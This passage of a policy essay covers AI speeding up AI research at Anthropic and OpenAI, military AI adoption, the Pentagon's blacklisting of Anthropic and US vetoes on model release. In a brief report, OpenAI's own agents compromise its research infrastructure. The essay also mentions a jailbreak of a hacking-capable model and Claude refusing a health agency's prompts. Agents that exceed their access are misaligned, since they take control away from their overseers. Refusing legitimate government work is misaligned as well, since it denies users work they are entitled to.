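| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case it has accelerated less than the main estimate suggests, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. The tests are also getting too easy for the best models, which makes differences between them hard to measure.

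Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Adding the recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who judge the pace from products will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

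Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

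METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

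In the same week, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones. Anthropic therefore accepts that a large acceleration is at least close, but has not fully endorsed METR's view that a doubling has already happened.

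### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million.

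An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. Attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them, which is a more telling sign.

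OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. From January into July 2026, the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours. This suggests that people's help still improved results in research when it had mostly stopped doing so in short laboratory tasks.

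Google has published less about its research, and does not seem to have published an estimate of how much of it AI leads. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that AI generated nearly half of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In May 2025 Google gave a concrete example of AI improving AI. AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini models propose and test programs, found a way to run one important calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

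No law required these companies to release comparable numbers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". TechSpot says technology firms now boast about the share of their code that AI writes. Nobody can therefore rank the companies by how well they integrate AI, so version B's prediction about which of them will win remains untested.

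### From a better model to the next one

The feedback loop works like this:

1. A company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers before anyone else has it.
2. Agents running on the model write code, run experiments and fix failures, so researchers can test more ideas.
3. Some of the ideas are "compute multipliers", improvements that get more capability out of the same computing power.
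4. The company uses the best ones to train its next model, which is better at research than the last, and gives that model to its researchers.

Speeding up one step of the loop speeds up the whole loop by much less. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to be to double the overall pace. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

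Cotra notes that capability depends on both compute multipliers and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally to progress of one unit a year, each supplied half a unit. To double the pace to two units without faster growth in compute, the multipliers would have to supply 1.5 units, three times as many as before. If the multipliers used to supply two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

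Finding multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula she uses, with both equally important,

research output = √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers would therefore have to become four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace. Because they would use up the easy ideas sooner, they would need a larger boost to sustain that pace, perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

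The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is a guess about how research works and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized an earlier staff survey because outsiders did not know what the question was or how long people had spent answering it. Still, the calculation explains how Anthropic can report enormous increases in code while METR finds only a doubling in results.

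The loop could keep getting faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive because it assumes that each new model helps enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Experiments also need computing power, no matter how quickly an agent can think of them.

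### What a doubled pace does to a lead

It helps to measure capability in years of progress at the old pace. A leader who is a year ahead is then one unit ahead. Suppose the leader's pace doubles and a rival's does not. After a year the leader has gained two units and the rival one, so the gap has grown from one unit to two. After *t* years at *r* times the old pace, the gap is

1 + (*r* − 1)*t*.

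METR would not be surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so the gap after a year could be from 1.3 to 3 units.

The rival may accelerate too, and a great deal depends on when it does.

| When the rival's pace doubles | Gap now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| When it reaches the level at which the leader's pace doubled | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| At the same time as the leader's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

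The middle row shows a rival that has to build its own research tools. It stays a year behind, but twice as much progress now happens in a year. The bottom row shows a rival that can buy equally good tools at once. Its lag shrinks to six months, because at the new pace it can cover one unit of progress in that time.

Companies sell most of their models to anyone who can pay, which helps rivals stay near the bottom row. But the leading companies use their newest models internally first, and the longer they delay releasing them, the more the race resembles the upper rows. Buying models does not put an armed force in the race if it does no AI research of its own.

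### Maven, a chatbot and robot wingmen

Armed forces have also put a lot of effort into combining people with machines. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and software could help by picking out vehicles and buildings. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, which gathers information from satellites, drones and other sensors on a single map and helps staff match targets to weapons. In May 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and runs part of Maven, counted more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. The Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion through 2029 in the same month.

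Maven seems to save a great deal of labour. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco described exercises in which about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lacey's later figures for Maven and Claude measure speed, and neither set of figures measures whether the targets were correct. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. At that level of accuracy, a person checking the software's identifications should easily improve them.

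GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, launched with a version of Google's Gemini, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told everyone to start using it immediately. By February 2026, two months later, the Pentagon counted about 1.1 million users among roughly 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. This is remarkably fast adoption for a military organisation, although the count includes people who logged in only once. Much of the use is ordinary office work, such as drafting documents and summarising reports.

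People at OpenAI use AI far more intensively than the Pentagon's 1.1 million users do. If each of those users consumed $600 of computing a day, as the median OpenAI researcher does, 250 working days would cost about $165 billion, more than three times the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for all its AI infrastructure.

The third kind of integration pairs crewed fighters with uncrewed jets. The US Air Force wants jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, carrying weapons or sensors and taking risks that a pilot should not. A pilot gives the aircraft a task, and its software does the flying. In 2024 the Air Force planned to spend $8.9 billion on the programme over five years, and it has talked of buying about 1,000 aircraft. Two competing prototypes, by General Atomics and Anduril, made their first flights in August and October 2025. In a separate test that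 October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a drone from a tablet in the cockpit. These programmes are much less mature than Maven, and nobody knows how many such aircraft a busy pilot could manage in combat.

### Why armed forces integrate more slowly

Classification slows armed forces' adoption of new AI models. A company can give its staff a new model the day training ends, but an armed force has to install it on separate networks for different levels of secrecy and then test whether it works for each job. If the company replaces its models every few months, the model may be out of date by the time the tests finish.

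The Pentagon is also slow to buy AI. In late November 2026, most of the AI money it had requested in April was still in doubt. Claude's share of leadership in Anthropic's research had risen from about 1 to 26 per cent in less time than had passed since that request. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and in December 2023 that it had not properly defined or identified its AI workforce. It is hard to put AI specialists where they are most useful without knowing who they are. Fragmented data add to the delay.

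Companies may come to face some of the same obstacles as classified programmes if they have to keep their best models from much of their staff. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions and paused some training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on the model into more secure environments. The computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but work on other models took up most of the spare capacity, so the research organisation as a whole barely slowed down.

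Armed forces have advantages in other respects. They have their own operational data, and a commander can order a whole unit to change how it works, which a company selling software to that unit cannot do. Armed forces will also pay for a capability with no civilian market, and keep paying when early versions fail. These strengths should make them good at adapting AI to war once they have it.

### What each side gets better at

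Version B's third premise, that civilian laboratories combine people and machines better than military ones, seems true for AI research in 2026. The evidence is lopsided, since no armed force is known to be running a comparable research effort. The Pentagon integrates AI into targeting, flying and administration, and may be very good at some of this, but version B is not about these uses.

| Where people work with AI | What improves with use | Who can build on the improvement |
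|---|---|---|
| AI companies' research | Training methods, and so the next general model | The company, at once |
| Project Maven | Finding and choosing targets | Armed forces that use it |
| GenAI.mil | Office work and staff planning | The Pentagon, and suppliers if it shares what it learns |
| Crewed and uncrewed aircraft | Tactics and flight software | The Air Force and its contractors |

A researcher at Anthropic who works faster can help produce a better Claude, which speeds up the researcher's work again. Faster work by a targeting officer produces more targets instead. The officer may get better at using Maven, and engineers may improve its software, but neither makes the underlying general-purpose model better at mathematics or designing experiments.

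Military funding is also small compared with what AI companies spend. The Pentagon's four contracts of July 2025 are worth at most $800 million in total, less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026.

Anthropic was already one of the leaders in February 2026, when Claude led less than 1 per cent of its research, so this kind of integration cannot have put it there. If METR is right, integration has since begun to matter a great deal.

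Military use would improve the general capability of AI models if companies could learn from it. The contracts allow companies and armed forces to exchange information. If officers' corrections to an agent's plans were used in training, a model might learn to plan against opponents who deceive it, a skill it would rarely learn from office work. But secrecy limits how much an armed force can share, and however much it shares, the company would still be the one building the better model.

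An armed force could also start its own loop. It would need researchers working on general models, a large share of its chips set aside for their experiments, and AI agents good enough to help them. The Pentagon's proposed "strategic training core" could provide some of the computing power. Commercial models could serve as the agents, but the military laboratory would start each round behind the companies unless it got their unreleased models as soon as their own researchers did.

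## Government and military power over civilian AI

An armed force that cannot build the best models has to get them from companies, which its government may be willing to pressure. In 2025 and 2026 the US government, which had not built a frontier model of its own, bought civilian models, blacklisted one of the companies that made them, and held back the release of other models.

### What the Pentagon bought

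In July 2025, the Pentagon's office for data and AI awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under what CDAO (2025) called a "commercial-first approach". The companies would build "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon also wanted the companies to learn more about its problems.

Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of a possible $200 million to OpenAI. Even the full $200 million was 2 per cent of the $10 billion a year that OpenAI said it was earning, so the Pentagon could not expect much influence as a customer. An OpenAI official said that the company's usage policies would apply, including a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI's later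 red lines rule out autonomous weapons rather than weapons in general.

More is known about Anthropic's terms because they were litigated. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic limits what people do with its commercial models by training them to refuse some requests, running software that can detect and stop harmful use, and making customers agree to a usage policy.

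Anthropic gave up much of this for Claude Gov. The monitoring software could record risk scores but not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

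Once the Pentagon had its copy of the model, Anthropic's main practical influence was the behaviour it had already trained into it. Such behaviour can hinder a government user. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, which needed Anthropic's help to get around the problem.

### The dispute over two restrictions

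In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months exchanging draft clauses. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

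Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work and a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic claimed to know how its models fail, but did not claim to know how to run a military operation. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

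The Pentagon's objection was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. President Trump later put it more crudely, accusing the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. A serious argument for this position is that elected officials answer for the use of force, and an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to ask whether a lawful order breaches a supplier's terms.

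But the Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for some time. While they were in force, its own security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. Both sides could have kept their principles if the Pentagon had bought a different model.

Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors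 could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon was therefore prepared to keep using Claude for as long as six months despite the stated risk. That makes sense if Claude was hard to replace, as Lacey's report of a tenfold gain in targeting speed suggests, but it fits poorly with a fear of sabotage.

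### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two places on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum's main argument was that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

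Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and was still discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive settings. MeriTalk reported that she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal.

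The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had already refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

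On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

The two rulings conflict in spirit, but both can be in force because they apply different laws. The California ruling struck down the wider boycott, while the appeals ruling kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain, including contractors' work on Pentagon systems.

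On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

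The dispute was expensive for Anthropic, which told the court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the government had not tried to tell Anthropic what to research or how to train its next model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act could have come closer to that, since making Claude fit for autonomous weapons would probably have meant retraining it, but he never carried out the threat.

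### Nineteen days without Fable

The government's next intervention affected the public as well. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The part about new models works like this:

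1. Officials create classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the head of a military agency decides which civilian models the scheme covers. The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order describes the framework as voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

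Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

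The government's concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It said that no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

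The government had a reason to be cautious, since a flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is exceptionally good at hacking. Outsiders cannot weigh the government's concern against Anthropic's reply because the letter gave no details of it, and Anthropic says officials described the evidence only verbally.

In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to work through the government's security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after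 a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

OpenAI had a similar experience, though without a formal order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners were to get access, that the request came from two White House offices, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July the general release got what Axios called a green light. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company does not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems, among others.

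### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both the left and the right call the result a licensing system. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that events had proved the order's voluntary programme to be involuntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case, which is that the government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an instruction, even though no single step creates a licence.

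The order's disclaimer is the obvious reply and has some legal weight. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a new law or existing legal authority, and that the order cited no such authority. Courts would quickly stop an attempt to enforce such a scheme.

The export-control directive matters more than this reply implies. The government made Anthropic withdraw its models by using a power it already had, separate from the executive order. Unlike the voluntary framework, an export control is legally binding, and few AI companies could run a commercial model without foreign customers or staff. According to Politico, Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

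The GPT-5.6 release is weaker evidence of coercion because OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway. A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive against Anthropic. Both restrictions were short, and the public later got Fable and GPT-5.6. Mythos had been limited to selected users even before the directive.

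"Licensing" therefore fairly describes the effect, though not the law. A proper licensing scheme would tell applicants what they had to do. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

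### Chinese law and Chinese practice

The Chinese state has broader legal powers over its companies. Military-civil fusion is its policy of getting civilian and military organisations to share technology, people and facilities, so that an advance on one side quickly helps the other. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has led a central commission for it since 2017. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

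Since August 2023, companies in China have also had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. China had a formal check on release almost three years before the United States improvised one. The rule does not apply to models that a company keeps for its own research.

These laws give officials strong leverage in any negotiation, but they are not evidence that the army directs what AI companies build. The intelligence law is vague about what cooperation includes. Military-civil fusion is partly an attempt to move civilian technology to the army more easily, and Xi would not have needed a commission for this if it were already happening.

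The documented military uses look fairly ordinary. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but anyone could download the model. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek's models. A tender shows what a buyer wants, which may differ from what its soldiers use. Much of the army's buying is secret, so the public cases could be the least impressive.

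In all these cases, the army or researchers connected with it started from a model that civilians had built, as the Pentagon does. The models were open-weight, so nobody needed the company's permission, and a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not have arisen.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials have tried to influence research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training ran into persistent technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. The officials were trying to influence a more important decision than any the US government had interfered with in June 2026, but they failed.

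### A veto over release and the direction of research

To pass the test of control, a government has to make at least half of the important decisions. If development and deployment each account for half of them, a government that made all the deployment decisions and none of the development decisions would barely pass.

| Case | What the government decided | What the company decided | Government control? |
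|---|---|---|---|
| Models under the Pentagon contracts, as a whole | Little beyond its own purchases | Training, behaviour, release and price | No |
| The copies on military networks | Users, networks and nearly all tasks | Trained behaviour and a few banned uses | Probably |
| Claude after the blacklisting | Whether the Pentagon and its contractors could use it | Everything else | No |
| Fable and Mythos, 12 June to 1 July | Who could use them and when they returned | Training and safeguards | No, though it controlled deployment |
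| GPT-5.6, before its general release | The early customers, and in effect the release date | Training, safeguards and price | No |
| Leading Chinese models | Permission for public release, with some pressure over chips | Most research and training, as far as outsiders can tell | Probably not |

The copy on a military network passes because its development ends before the Pentagon gets it. A different weighting could change the result for Fable. Someone who thinks the decision to release a dangerous model matters more than everything before it would say that the US government controlled Fable for 19 days.

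A veto lets a government keep a model from the public, but it doesn't let the government decide what the next model will be good at or make anyone build it. In June 2026, for example, the US government could not have used the executive order or the export controls to get a model designed for naval warfare.

Still, a veto can affect research indirectly. A company that expects officials to examine its next model will train it with the examination in mind, and Anthropic agreed to assign researchers to that kind of work. The June directive also went further than a ban on sales by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of the company's best research tools. A longer ban of that kind could have slowed work on the next model considerably.

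A veto that covered only public release would slow the leader much less, because it could keep using its newest model for research while customers waited. Rivals that depend on buying the model would fall further behind, as would an armed force without early access. The executive order's 30-day window gives the US government such access before outside partners, but the company may already have been using the model for much longer than 30 days.

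### Whether a refusal is a reason to build

Contested access to civilian AI might still lead an armed force to build its own general AI. In the earlier illustrative model, a project to build it was worth *p*(1 − *s*)*V*, where *p* is how much the project raises the chance of being first, *V* is the value of being first and *s* is the spillover from civilians. With *p* at 0.02 and *V* at 1,000, building was worthwhile if the project's value exceeded 10, the benefit of teaming people with existing AI.

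The Anthropic dispute makes it reasonable to treat spillover as uncertain. Suppose that a willing supplier provides a spillover of 0.8, that each of *n* equally good suppliers refuses with probability *q*, and that they decide independently. The armed force gets nothing only if all of them refuse, so its expected spillover is

*s* = 0.8 × (1 − *qⁿ*).

If they all refuse, it may still be able to download an open-weight model some months behind. The last column assumes this fallback provides a spillover of 0.3. The chance of refusal is 50 per cent throughout, and all the numbers are invented.

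| Suppliers | Value of building, no fallback | Value of building, with an open-weight fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

An armed force with one supplier and no fallback should build its own AI, but a second supplier or a usable open-weight model is enough to change that. The Pentagon behaved roughly this way. On the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Fortune (2026) reported that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own "safety stack" of protections. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified work. Anthropic's refusal had left the Pentagon without a supplier it valued, but it still had access to frontier AI.

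The model assumes that suppliers decide independently and are equally good, but both assumptions could fail as general AI gets closer. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so a demand that one company finds unacceptable could also cause trouble at the others. If AI speeds up AI research and one company pulls far ahead, the Pentagon will in effect be back in the top row of the table, with a single supplier for the model it most wants and an open-weight fallback that is falling further behind.

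Even if a company refused access to its AI, the government would probably not respond first by building its own. When a company refused, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Compelling a company to hand over a finished model takes a legal order and perhaps a court case, while building an equivalent takes researchers, chips and years. Refused access therefore gives a government more reason to take control of civilian AI than to have its military build a rival.

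There is little public evidence that any military has started its own general AI project. The closest example in the United States is the "strategic training core" in the Pentagon's budget request of April 2026, two months after the break with Anthropic. But a budget request takes many months to prepare, so the Pentagon probably planned the core before the dispute. It also seems more likely to use the core to adapt commercial models than to build its own general AI.

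The Chinese army, by contrast, cannot count on American companies or on a steady supply of the best chips, so it can expect little spillover from the leaders. That would be a reason to build its own AI if it had the means. But the chip shortage that holds back China's companies would also hold back a military project, and the army can already use what those companies make. Taking chips from DeepSeek or Alibaba to start a rival project would weaken the civilian developers the army now depends on.
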